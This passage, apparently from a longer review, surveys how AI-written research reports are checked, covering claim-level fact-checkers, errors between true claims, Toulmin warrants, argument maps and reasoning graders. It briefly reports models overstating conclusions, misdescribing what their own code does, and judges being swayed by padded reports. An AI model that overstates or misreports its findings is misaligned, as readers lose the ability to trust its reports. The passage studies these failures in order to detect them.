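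Das, Ahmed and colleagues controlled the evidence more tightly in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), which covers six reports that three language models wrote about the contents of two Android phones. The researchers split the reports into 612 claims and compared them with records that people had reviewed in advance. They found 424 supported claims, 163 unsupported, 4 contradicted, and 4 overstated or incomplete, and excluded the other 17. As with the research agents, claims without adequate support were much more common than claims that the evidence contradicted.

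In the first case, all three models included all 27 facts that the evidence allowed them to report, but Gemini gave valid citations for 168 of the 189 claims that needed one, Qwen for 145 of 189, and Llama for none of its 135. A report can therefore contain all the right facts and still leave the reader unable to trace any of them. In the second case, a stress test in which the evidence allowed no reportable findings, the models still produced 65 claims, 38 of them unsupported. A checker limited to "true" or "false" would handle unsupported claims badly, since the file neither proves nor disproves many of them.

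A good report needs more than correct facts. Han and colleagues used a language model, with guidance from specialists, to score reports on 50 expert-level topics against 101 fixed criteria. The five research agents got 7.1 to 7.7 out of 10 for format and style, but 4.6 to 5.4 for sound analysis and 4.1 to 4.7 for doing what the request asked. GPT-5 without web search scored higher than all five on analysis, at 6.2, but got only 2.1 for the integrity of its information, compared with 6.0 to 7.1 for the research agents. Han and colleagues suggest that pulling in many outside sources can blur the argument. Checking each claim against its source would not detect a blurred argument.

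### Why most flags can be wrong

An accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if false claims are rare. Suppose 10 of a report's 100 claims are false, which is within the range that *DeepResearchEval* found. If a checker catches 8 of the 10 but also flags 9 of the 90 true claims, 9 of its 17 flags are false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
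| True claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 17 flags (47%) are right. The checker's accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a checker would score if it never flagged anything. It is still useful, because someone who rechecks the 17 flagged claims will find most of the errors without reading the other 83. But deleting every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones.

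These invented rates are close to real ones. DeepFact-Eval wrongly flagged about 12% of the supported claims in its test, which would mean about 11 false alarms in this report. SAFE, one of the older pipelines, wrongly flagged 59%, which would mean about 53 false alarms and at most 10 correct flags.

Splitting can make this worse. Suppose a program divides each of the 100 claims into three, and each false claim contains only one false part. The report now has 300 claims, but still only 10 false ones. If the checker keeps the same error rates, it catches 8 of the false claims and also flags 29 of the 290 true ones, so only 22% of its flags are right. The error rates would improve if smaller claims are easier to judge, which they may be. But to keep false alarms at 9, the checker would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 3%.

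## Which errors survive when every claim checks out?

Suppose the Riverton councillor checks the report's first three sentences and finds them all true, including the 20% fall in injuries. But cycling injuries also fell by 20% in the neighbouring towns, which built no lanes. Whatever reduced injuries there, perhaps mild weather or slower traffic, could have done the same in Riverton, so the argument for the fourth sentence fails. The lanes might still have helped, for instance if cycling grew only in Riverton, but the report doesn't show that.

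A program that checks each claim separately might even pass the fourth sentence. If the council's press release says the lanes made cycling safer, the program will find a passage that matches the claim, even though the press release has no better evidence than the report.

### Six errors between claims

The Riverton error lies in the step from the facts to the conclusion. The table gives six errors of this general kind, and the individual facts in each example are true.

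| Error | Riverton example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal leap | Injuries fell after the lanes opened, so the lanes caused the fall. | Injury figures from towns without new lanes |
| Misleading order | "The lanes opened, and injuries fell by 20%." The whole fall came between January and April, before the opening in May. | Monthly injury figures |
| Merged identities | The injury figures come from one town called Riverton and the bridge count from another. | The county each figure refers to |
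| Omitted counter-evidence | The report leaves out a second counter, which showed fewer cyclists. | A list of all the town's counters |
| Overstated conclusion | Injuries fell in one town in one year, so protected lanes prevent injuries everywhere. | Results from other towns and years |
| Shared source | Three news articles confirm the 40 injuries, but all three copied the number from one press release. | Where each article got its number |

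These categories overlap. The causal leap, for example, is only persuasive because the report omits the neighbouring towns.

Some of these errors don't need a stated conclusion. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) discuss a sentence saying that John fought with Marilyn and decided to end their relationship. Most readers will assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had made up his mind before the fight, both halves are true but those readers are wrong about what happened. Similarly, if Riverton's council deleted the fourth sentence of its report to satisfy a checker, the other three would still suggest that the lanes worked.

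A checker based on strict logic can still accept a misleading claim. Chan and colleagues point out that "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" logically implies "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because an "or" statement is true if either part is. But readers would take the second sentence to mean that other countries might face higher tariffs, which the first sentence doesn't support.

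### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie to find out whether checkers notice when an account puts true events in the wrong order. They started with 1,303 long texts, either television transcripts or passages from books, each with a correct summary. They then produced false versions of each summary in three steps:

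1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, split the summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list.
3. The model wrote a new account from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones before it.

In the paper's main example, Mike's violence comes first, followed by the breakup and Amy's outing with John. In the false version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence, which shifts the blame to Amy.

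The amount of shuffling determines how hard the false account is to detect. Zheng and colleagues measure it as

shuffle degree = pairs of events in reversed order ÷ all pairs of events

Each summary has four false accounts, with shuffle degrees from 80–90% (the easiest level) to 5–15% (the hardest). Five events make 10 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives a shuffle degree of 10%, which falls within the hardest level. Two annotators read 200 of the false accounts and found that at least 96% at every level had a different meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

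Each checker scored every account. The results are in AUC, roughly the percent chance that a correct account scores higher than a false one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

| Checker | What it judges | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
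| DoveScore | Facts and their order | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even though it used the same model that scored 64.23 when it read the whole text. A better model would not fix this, because even a perfect fact checker would find every fact true in both versions, give every text 100%, and get an AUC of exactly 50. The whole-text result is much more likely to be out of date, because it came from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini and current models are far better at reading long texts.

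DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own attempt at a repair. It divides a text into event facts ("Dr. Lin submitted her resignation") and descriptive facts ("Octopuses have three hearts"), and checks each one against the source. It then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text, and computes the shuffle degree between the two lists. The final score is

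DoveScore = α × E × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × D

where α is the share of facts that are events, E is the share of events that are correct, and D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct. Suppose a text has six events and four descriptive facts, all true, but 6 of the 15 pairs of events are in the wrong order. FActScore would give it 100%. DoveScore gives it 0.6 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, or 76%.

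By checking the order of events, DoveScore scored almost 15 points higher than FActScore. But it was only one point ahead of the same model reading the whole text, and slightly behind it at the hardest level. The test shows that a claim-based checker can recover information lost when a text is split into claims, but it gives little reason to split the text, except that scoring each fact helps a reader locate an error. The test also used machine-written plots from television and fiction, which depend on sequence more than most business reports do.

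### Two people in one biography

A report can also combine facts that are true of different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave language models five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man known for American football. No such person existed, but the FActScore is 100% because each date matches a Wikipedia page.

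The corrected score, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks every fact against that page alone, so one of Hanley's two dates must fail. Another biography, supposedly of the explorer John Hemming, combined facts from the pages of three men with that name. It scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

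Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reverses the order of the bottom two. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama got a high FActScore because it was good at copying sentences from the passages, but it was worse than Tulu at keeping different people separate. Their automated D-FActScore gave Llama 86.4%, so the software missed some of the mixing that human readers noticed.

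All three models are from 2023, and newer ones probably confuse namesakes less often. But FActScore would still pass any remaining confusion, and the risk extends beyond people. A business report could combine one company's revenue with the debts of another company that has the same name.

### Half-truths and omissions

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as a claim that is factually correct but misleading because it omits critical context. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a headline that said electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census but left out that the government would provide them. Fact-checkers use the term more loosely. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact applies its "Half True" rating to statements that are only partially accurate and leave out important details or take things out of context (reproduced in *Recon, Answer,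 Verify*, 2025).

Errors like these are common in public debate. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) compiled 2,216 messages from 2019 to 2025 that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and identified the main way each one misled readers. A language model proposed the labels and people verified them. The table covers the 2,052 messages that received a label.

| Main way of misleading | Messages | Share |
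|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 509 | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration | 468 | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 361 | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 330 | 16.1% |
| Wrong context | 230 | 11.2% |
| Wrong attribution | 154 | 7.5% |

Unsupported inference and omission, which can both mislead using only true statements, account for 42% of the messages. In one example, a post gives accurate figures for an American poverty measure and implies that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Joe Biden's increased it, but leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures. This proportion doesn't carry over to AI-generated reports, because most of the messages came from politicians and social media, and fact-checkers choose claims that look suspicious.

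Yi then tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the same messages, giving them some background but not the fact-checkers' evidence. The models were good at predicting what a reader would conclude, and 84% to 97% of their answers fully matched the reference. They were much worse at naming how the message misled, particularly when it left something out. The best model, Claude Fable 5, had an average F1 of only 0.52 across the possible labels.

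Nobody can identify an omission from the text alone, because doing so requires some idea of what a complete account would contain. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews, where the full article supplies the missing context. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) compares an article with related coverage and writes out the missing fact as a sentence. Tang and colleagues' program, TRACER, infers what a claim is meant to suggest and estimates how much the hidden facts would change that impression. Adding TRACER to existing checkers raised their F1 on half-true claims by up to 16 points.

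A checker could compare a research agent's report with the pages that the agent opened but did not cite, looking for evidence against the conclusion. In the Riverton case, this would work if the agent had opened a page with the neighbouring towns' figures and ignored it, but not if it had never looked for one.

### When conclusions go beyond the results

The research agent Kosmos is a useful test case because every statement in its reports cites either a publication or a notebook of code. Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three of its reports, without showing them the code or papers behind the statements. The scientists checked statements about data by analysing the dataset themselves, and statements about the literature by searching for papers. They judged whether each interpretation was a reasonable inference from the report and its context, which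 they were to assume was correct.

The paper gives only percentages for each type of statement, but the counts below are the only ones that fit those percentages. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each accuracy rate, assuming the statements are a random sample.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
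| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation or synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

Nineteen statements are too few to establish how often Kosmos's interpretations are right, which might be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the time. There is better evidence that they are less reliable than its other statements. If all types were equally reliable, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the statements come from three reports, so the gap could reflect something peculiar to those reports.

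Since the scientists assumed that the context was correct, the eight failed interpretations are failures of inference. One concerned mice whose brains had cooled. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of certain brain fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos called this a "modest yet coherent shift" and concluded that it pointed to a mechanism for adapting to cold. The evaluator replied that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and that the change might be too small to protect the brain. A reader who followed the link could confirm all three percentages without discovering this problem.

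Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims, and think that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They say that a typical account of one discovery has 25 claims based on only eight or nine of Kosmos's analyses and literature searches, so one mistake can affect several claims. In one case, an evaluator found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a correlation look much stronger than it was. Any other claim based on those values would be wrong too, and agreement between such claims would not confirm them.

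Kosmos is now a year old, and newer models make a related error much less often. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines cases where a model writes code to predict a risk and then misdescribes what the code does. For example, one response described its program as predicting whether a family would be referred to child welfare services again if the agency did not take up the first referral, but the program was trained on both cases the agency took up and cases it didn't. When prompts gave context about the task, older models made such misleading claims in 131 of 1,619 responses (8.1%), and frontier models in 2 of 1,350 (0.15%). Without methodological guidance, the rate fell less, from 3.8% to 1.1%. But matching a description to code is a narrower task than judging what a result means, so models may not have improved as quickly at interpretation.

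### How doubts add up

Even if a report contains none of these errors, a conclusion that needs several premises is less certain than any one of them. Suppose a conclusion depends on five premises, each 95% likely to be true, and the premises are independent. The chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If the inference from the premises to the conclusion also has a 0.8 chance of being sound, the chance that the whole argument holds is

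0.77 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62

A reader who sees five claims marked "95%" may therefore be far too confident in the conclusion. Even if the reader confirms all five beyond doubt, confidence in the conclusion should rise only from 62% to 80%, because the inference is still uncertain.

Kosmos's rates give a worse result. Five data statements that are each 85.5% likely to be accurate are all accurate 46% of the time. If the inference is sound 57.9% of the time, the whole argument holds 26% of the time. This is only an illustration, since both rates are uncertain and a scientist would not choose premises at random.

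The 62% is the chance that this argument works, and the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Riverton's lanes might have prevented injuries even if the report's bridge count was wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the premises are independent, and often they aren't. Dependence can make a chain of necessary premises more reliable than the calculation suggests. If all five come from one reliable register, they may be true or false together, and the chance that all are true could be as high as 95%. In the worst case, where no two are ever wrong at the same time, the chance is 75%.

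When several sources support the same claim, dependence between them can make it more likely that they are all wrong. Suppose three articles report 40 injuries in Riverton, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three copied one press release and the only risk is that the press release was wrong, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single article. A report with three evidence links looks equally well supported in both cases, unless the links record where each article got its number.

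### Can a checker treat the inference as another claim?

Supporters of claim-level checking can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that an inference can itself be written as a claim and checked like any other. Programs that split text into claims already do this to some extent. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) prompts a model to restore any relation of time, cause or comparison that a claim has lost, and Magomere and colleagues have their model list such relations before it splits a sentence. "Mike's violence came before Amy's outing with John" and "Both dates belong to the same Dick Hanley" are ordinary claims that a checker can compare with a source.

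DoveScore and D-FActScore both work because they check a kind of relation chosen in advance, and because the source shows whether that relation is correct. A transcript shows which event came first, and a Wikipedia page shows which person a birthday belongs to.

A causal inference is harder to check because the report's own sources may not settle it. The missing claim in the Riverton report is roughly "Injuries fell more in Riverton than they would have without the lanes." The council notice, the injury register and the bridge counter can't confirm or refute this. A checker limited to those three sources should answer "not enough evidence", which would be a useful warning. A checker that can search more widely might find the neighbouring towns' figures, but only if it looks for a comparison. In the Kosmos evaluation, experts could judge inferences one at a time when they had the context,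 but they needed specialist knowledge to do so.

The reply also works only if someone has identified the inference. For inferences that the text merely suggests, Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion". A language model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim, and a checker tests each one. The claim's score depends on how many of these conclusions the evidence supports. For Riverton, the list would presumably include "The lanes caused the fall in injuries", even if the council had deleted its fourth sentence. Yi's results suggest that current models would be good at writing such lists. But Chan and colleagues have not tested the method, and they warn that a model may invent conclusions that no reader would draw.

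There is also no agreed test of whether a set of claims captures what the original text meant. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to turn a public statement into a checkable claim. They argue that restoring the names and dates isn't enough, because the claim may also need a definite population, period and measure. For example, "The lanes made cycling safer" could refer to total injuries or injuries per cyclist, and to the streets with lanes or the whole town. A checker has to decide which of these the report means before checking the inference.

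## How can the steps between claims be written down and checked?

Most reports mark an inference with a word like "therefore" but don't explain the reasoning, so someone has to write it out before anyone can check it. Philosophers and teachers of reasoning have methods for doing this by hand, and engineers use similar methods to argue that a system is safe. More recently, researchers have tried to automate parts of this work.

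### Toulmin's scheme

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published the best-known method in 1958. He imagined someone who makes a claim and has to defend it against a challenger (Hitchcock and Verheij, *Introduction*, 2006). Each part of the scheme answers a different question. The table shows Toulmin's own example, about a man named Harry, next to a version for Riverton.

| Part | Challenger's question | Harry | Riverton |
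|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | | Harry is a British subject. | The lanes made cycling safer. |
| Data | What have you got to go on? | Harry was born in Bermuda. | The lanes opened, injuries fell by 20% and the bridge count rose. |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. | When injuries fall after a town builds protected lanes, and cycling has not declined, the lanes are generally the cause. |
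| Backing | Why do you think that? | The British Nationality Acts | Studies of towns with and without new lanes |
| Qualifier | How sure are you? | Presumably | Probably |
| Rebuttal | When would the rule not apply? | Neither parent was British, or Harry changed nationality. | Injuries fell just as much in similar towns without new lanes. |

The Riverton report contains only the claim and the data. Anyone filling in the last row has to ask when a fall in injuries would not be due to the lanes, which leads them to consider the neighbouring towns.

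A warrant is a general rule. Hitchcock points out in *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) that the Bermuda rule covers Jane, Sarah and George as well as Harry, so a critic can test it on other people. Writing the rule out can be enough to expose a bad step. In one of his examples, a jealous husband concludes that his wife is having an affair because he saw her walking to the bus stop with a man from her office. His warrant would have to be that wives are always unfaithful with any male colleague who joins them on that walk.

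The same step can have several possible warrants. For example, people sometimes argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The warrant might be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or that anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing should be. A checker can test the step by asking whether any justified warrant would permit it, so finding one bad warrant is not enough to refute the argument. Hitchcock says it is a mistake to ask which warrant the argument "really" assumes.

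Critics have objected that in practice nobody can tell data and warrants apart, and Clark and colleagues left warrants out of micropublications for a similar reason. Hitchcock tested the objection on 50 arguments drawn at random from books in a university library and had no difficulty finding a warrant for 49 of them. The result is encouraging, but Hitchcock was defending the scheme and judged the difficulty himself. The test also doesn't show that two readers would write down the same warrant.

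### Argument maps

An argument map puts each claim in its own box and draws lines from reasons to the claims they support. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, explain the usual conventions. The conclusion goes at the top. Supporting reasons are green, objections are red, and objections to objections are orange. Square brackets mark an unstated premise.

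The most important distinction is between co-premises, also called linked premises, which support a claim only when combined, and reasons that support it on their own. Suppose someone argues for a holiday in Rome because it is beautiful, because the family could visit relatives there, and because they really need to visit those relatives. Rome's beauty is a reason by itself. The need to visit the relatives is a reason to choose Rome only if they are there, so it should be grouped with the claim that the family could visit them in Rome.

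The Riverton argument has one reason, made up of four co-premises:

- **Conclusion:** The lanes made cycling safer.
  - Riverton opened protected lanes in May 2025. (Council notice)
  - Cycling injuries fell by 20% from 2024 to 2025. (Injury register)
  - [Cycling did not decline.]
    - The bridge counter showed 1,300 cyclists on one Tuesday, against 1,000 a year before. (Counter records)
    - [One Tuesday on one bridge reflects a year of cycling across the town.]
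  - [The lanes caused the fall in injuries.]

Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding premises like those in brackets. Under the Rabbit Rule, nothing may appear in the conclusion that isn't in the premises, like a rabbit from a hat. The conclusion is that the lanes *made* cycling safer, but none of the report's facts is about a cause, so a causal premise must be missing. Under the Holding Hands Rule, any term in a premise that isn't in the conclusion must appear in another premise. "One Tuesday" and "bridge" appear only in the counter readings, so another premise has to connect them to cycling in the town as a whole.

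Every line of reasoning should end in a source that readers will accept. The claim that the lanes caused the fall has no source beneath it, and to support it the council would need a comparison with towns that built no lanes. The 20% fall in the neighbouring towns then becomes an objection, shown as a red box attached to the causal premise. Because the four premises work only together, the whole reason fails, even though the objection doesn't apply to the other three. It would not affect a separate reason, such as measurements showing that drivers now keep further from cyclists.

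But the rules apply only to the wording of the claims. They can show that a causal premise is missing, but the mapper still has to think of the neighbouring towns. A careless mapper could cite the council's press release as support for that premise and consider the map finished.

### Assurance cases

Engineers use a similar structure, the assurance case, to argue that a system will work as required. They often call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) describes the usual layout as a tree, with a safety goal at the top, layers of argument below it, and test reports or analysis results at the bottom. Guidelines and standards essentially specify only the evidence developers must produce. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, the chief novelty of an assurance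 case is that developers must also write out the argument.

A case for a train's brakes, for example, might cite tests on dry and wet rails. The argument would have to explain why those two conditions are enough, and a reviewer could object that the train also runs on ice. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets the demanding standard that the argument must be indefeasible. Roughly, this means that no overlooked fact, such as the neighbouring towns' figures in the Riverton case, would overturn it.

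There is little evidence on whether assurance cases help reviewers find faulty reasoning. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples of their use and reviewed the methods for evaluating them, but examples of use don't show that reviewers catch more mistakes. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020) still treated as open the questions of how well safety cases meet their intended needs and which research methods could establish this.

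Rushby (2017), in slides for a talk, reports that Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for putting a number on confidence in an assurance case. They changed the examples that the methods' own inventors had used and found that every method could give implausible results. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a case as a collection of evidence and ignoring the logic of the argument.

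### Scoring claims together

A program can make the same omission. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates probabilities for all the claims in a text together, so it can handle conflicting sources. It splits the text into claims and retrieves passages for each one. A language model then classifies each passage as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and estimates the probability of that relation. The model can also compare passages with one another. Every claim starts with a probability of 50% and every passage with 99%, or less if the source is unreliable.

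In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are certainly true, the weights are

claim true: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

claim false: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

and the claim's probability is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31. FactReasoner gives 0.32 because it allows a 1% chance that each passage is false. Then a third passage turns up that contradicts the second one but has no bearing on the claim itself. The case against the claim is now weaker, and its probability rises to 0.59.

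With Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model, FactReasoner had an F1 of 0.83 on 157 biographies in which people had labelled the facts, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's method. The gain came from comparing each claim with every passage, including those retrieved for other claims. Without that, F1 was 0.71. Adding the relations between passages, which the example above relies on, made no difference, because most of the related passages agreed with each other. On four other sets of texts, which had no human labels, FactReasoner's results were similar to those of the methods it was compared with.

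It also takes many more prompts than FActScore's method, which needs 31 for a biography with 31 claims. With three passages per claim, the same biography has up to 93 passages. Comparing every claim with every passage takes about 2,900 prompts, and comparing the passages with one another takes about 8,600 more.

FactReasoner has no links from one claim to another, so it can't check an inference. It would judge the Riverton conclusion by passages that mention lanes and safety, such as the press release, and would count the fall in injuries only if a retrieved passage mentioned it. The mathematics would allow a link from the premises to the conclusion, but someone would have to supply the link's strength, which a critic of the Riverton argument disputes.

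### Naming the premises of each step

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, do link claims to one another. They work with maths problems, which language models solve in a series of steps. A step's premises are the earlier steps that are enough to verify it, with none to spare. The method has three stages:

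1. A language model names the premises of each step.
2. The model checks the step's arithmetic by itself, and then checks its logic against those premises only.
3. A program follows the links and marks any step that is sound in itself but has a faulty premise.

Mukherjee and colleagues call the fault in stage 3 an accumulation error. For example, if step 2 gives a wrong count of 15 apples and step 5 correctly doubles it to 30, the result of step 5 is wrong because of the mistake in step 2.

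The table shows how often two models correctly classified steps in wrong solutions to school maths problems. Each model first saw all the earlier steps, and then only the premises it had named.

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps with an inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, named premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
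| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, named premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The paper's abstract gives an overall improvement of 6 to 16 percentage points. In the full results, which cover seven models on four sets of problems, accuracy rose by 2 to 17 points in 27 of the 28 comparisons and fell by 5 points in the other.

Much of the improvement on inherited errors comes from the program finding them by following links, while a model that sees all the earlier steps has to recognise them itself. The links would still be valuable in a long report. When Kosmos apparently mixed up the values for some of its mice, a program could have used such links to find every claim that depended on those values.

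This approach also causes more false alarms. On correct solutions to competition problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% and GPT-4o's from 99% to 92%. The labels are also imperfect, because another model, o1-preview, wrote them. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may need less help.

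Naming premises was fairly easy. The three best models found 89% to 98% of them, though 14% to 31% of the steps they named as premises were unnecessary. Missing a premise does more harm than adding an unnecessary one, because it leaves the checker without information it needs.

Maths suits this method unusually well because earlier steps can fully establish a later one. In the Riverton report, no set of sentences fully establishes the conclusion. A good checker would have to report that instead of naming the three nearest sentences as premises. The experiment didn't test whether models can do this.

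### Grading the reasoning in research reports

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning in reports like those research agents write. It assesses whether a reader can trace the report's structure, follow its explanation and verify its conclusions, and divides these criteria into eight dimensions, the last three of which come from Toulmin's scheme. Agreement between the human judges is scored on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

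| Dimension | What a good report does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment and claim clarity | Takes a clear position that answers the question | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | Gives each section a role in the argument | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | Keeps definitions, premises and numbers compatible | 0.42 |
| Concept introduction and transition | Introduces ideas before using them | 0.76 |
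| Local coherence | Connects neighbouring passages by explicit steps | 0.68 |
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Supports major claims with specific evidence | 0.78 |
| Warrants and causal reasoning | States why the evidence leads to the conclusion | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | Gives limits, uncertainty and alternatives | 0.74 |

The questions came from existing tests of research agents and from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Zhihu. Four language models wrote the reports from retrieved web pages. People then compared 1,572 pairs of reports on the same question, with three judges per pair, and chose the better report on each dimension and overall.

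For each pair, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a tailored guide with a question for every dimension, pointers to the relevant passages, and examples of good and bad reasoning. In a test on 200 pairs, overall agreement between the judges was 0.37 without a guide, 0.67 with fixed definitions of the dimensions, and 0.71 with the tailored guides, so most of the improvement came from defining the dimensions. The tailored guides may also increase agreement by pointing the judges to the same passages, which doesn't necessarily make their judgments correct.

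Zhao and colleagues also trained a model, LogicJudge, to make these comparisons. It agreed with the human verdict on 73% to 75% of pairs, depending on where the questions came from. A comparison counted only if LogicJudge picked the same winner with the two reports in either order. It beat the best alternative by one or two percentage points, which on the questions from research-agent tests is a single pair out of 102.

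The losing reports had faults that checking each claim separately could easily miss. One report on income in China divided households into groups whose shares add up to about 106% before counting the richest group. Another listed the financial risks and career benefits of leaving a job for a doctorate at Princeton but never explained how to weigh them. A third said that growth in the biomedical industry had driven demand for devices that break open cells. It could have made this checkable by explaining that more laboratory samples mean more cells to break open, which creates a bottleneck that laboratories buy devices to relieve.

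ReportLogic grades reasoning and leaves factual accuracy to other tests, so a well-argued report with false premises can do well. It also only compares reports with each other, so a report can win even if both leave out a warrant.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues damaged one dimension of a report and asked language models to compare it with the original. OpenAI's o3 was relatively prone to error when the damage was to a warrant or to the connection between neighbouring passages. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reason fills in the missing step and so doesn't detect the gap in the report. When they changed only a report's presentation, padding it with repetition was the most reliable way to sway the judges in its favour, including LogicJudge. Labelling existing statements as "evidence" also worked on some of them. The damage was artificial, which may make such tests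 too easy, since models in the maths experiment were consistently better at finding planted errors than natural ones.

### Disputed warrants and where to stop

If a critic rejects the Riverton warrant, the council needs backing for it, such as a study of other towns. The critic can then ask why that study applies to Riverton, and the answer would need its own warrant, and so on without end. Adding the warrant to the map as another premise doesn't stop this, because the step from the longer list to the conclusion still needs a rule that permits it.

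Toulmin accepted that people have to take some warrants for granted. According to Hitchcock and Verheij, the philosopher James Freeman complained that Toulmin never explained why anyone is entitled to do so. Freeman proposes sorting warrants by whether people can establish them through reason alone, experience, the rules of an institution or a judgement of value. The Bermuda rule depends on an institution, so the argument can stop at the statute, while the Riverton rule depends on experience and must be supported by observations from other towns.

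Davies and colleagues' practical answer is that every stopping point is provisional, and the mapper can add another layer if readers dispute it. A housemate's word is enough to establish that there is no milk in the fridge, but a much stranger claim needs more. Similarly, a council could stop earlier when deciding whether to repaint a lane than when deciding whether to build 100 km of lanes.

The number of claims grows quickly with each layer, though. Davies and colleagues teach that every argument has at least two co-premises. If each of those needs its own argument with two more, the five layers below the conclusion contain 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 claims. Checking every pair of claims in a 100-claim report for links takes 4,950 comparisons. Defenders of mapping reply that many unstated premises are too trivial to write down, and that most lines of reasoning soon reach a source nobody disputes.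 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes another way to keep the map small, which is to add only the weakest unstated premise that connects the stated ones to the conclusion. But that premise can be so narrow that it merely restates the disputed step.

The most serious problem for AI-written reports is that a model can supply a plausible warrant for a bad step. Asked to justify the Riverton conclusion, it might write that protected lanes keep cars away from cyclists, and link this to a good study. The warrant and the link would both be sound, but they would only explain how lanes can prevent injuries. They wouldn't show that the lanes caused Riverton's drop in injuries, which also happened in towns without protected lanes. A judge that rewards explicit warrants might even score this report higher than one without the warrant.

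A written warrant at least gives critics something specific to challenge, but this seems to help only if someone does challenge it. A separate checker could fill in Toulmin's rebuttal by listing the conditions under which the warrant would not apply, then searching for evidence of each. FactReasoner, the premise-linking method and ReportLogic all lack this step.

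## Does argument mapping make people better judges of reasoning?

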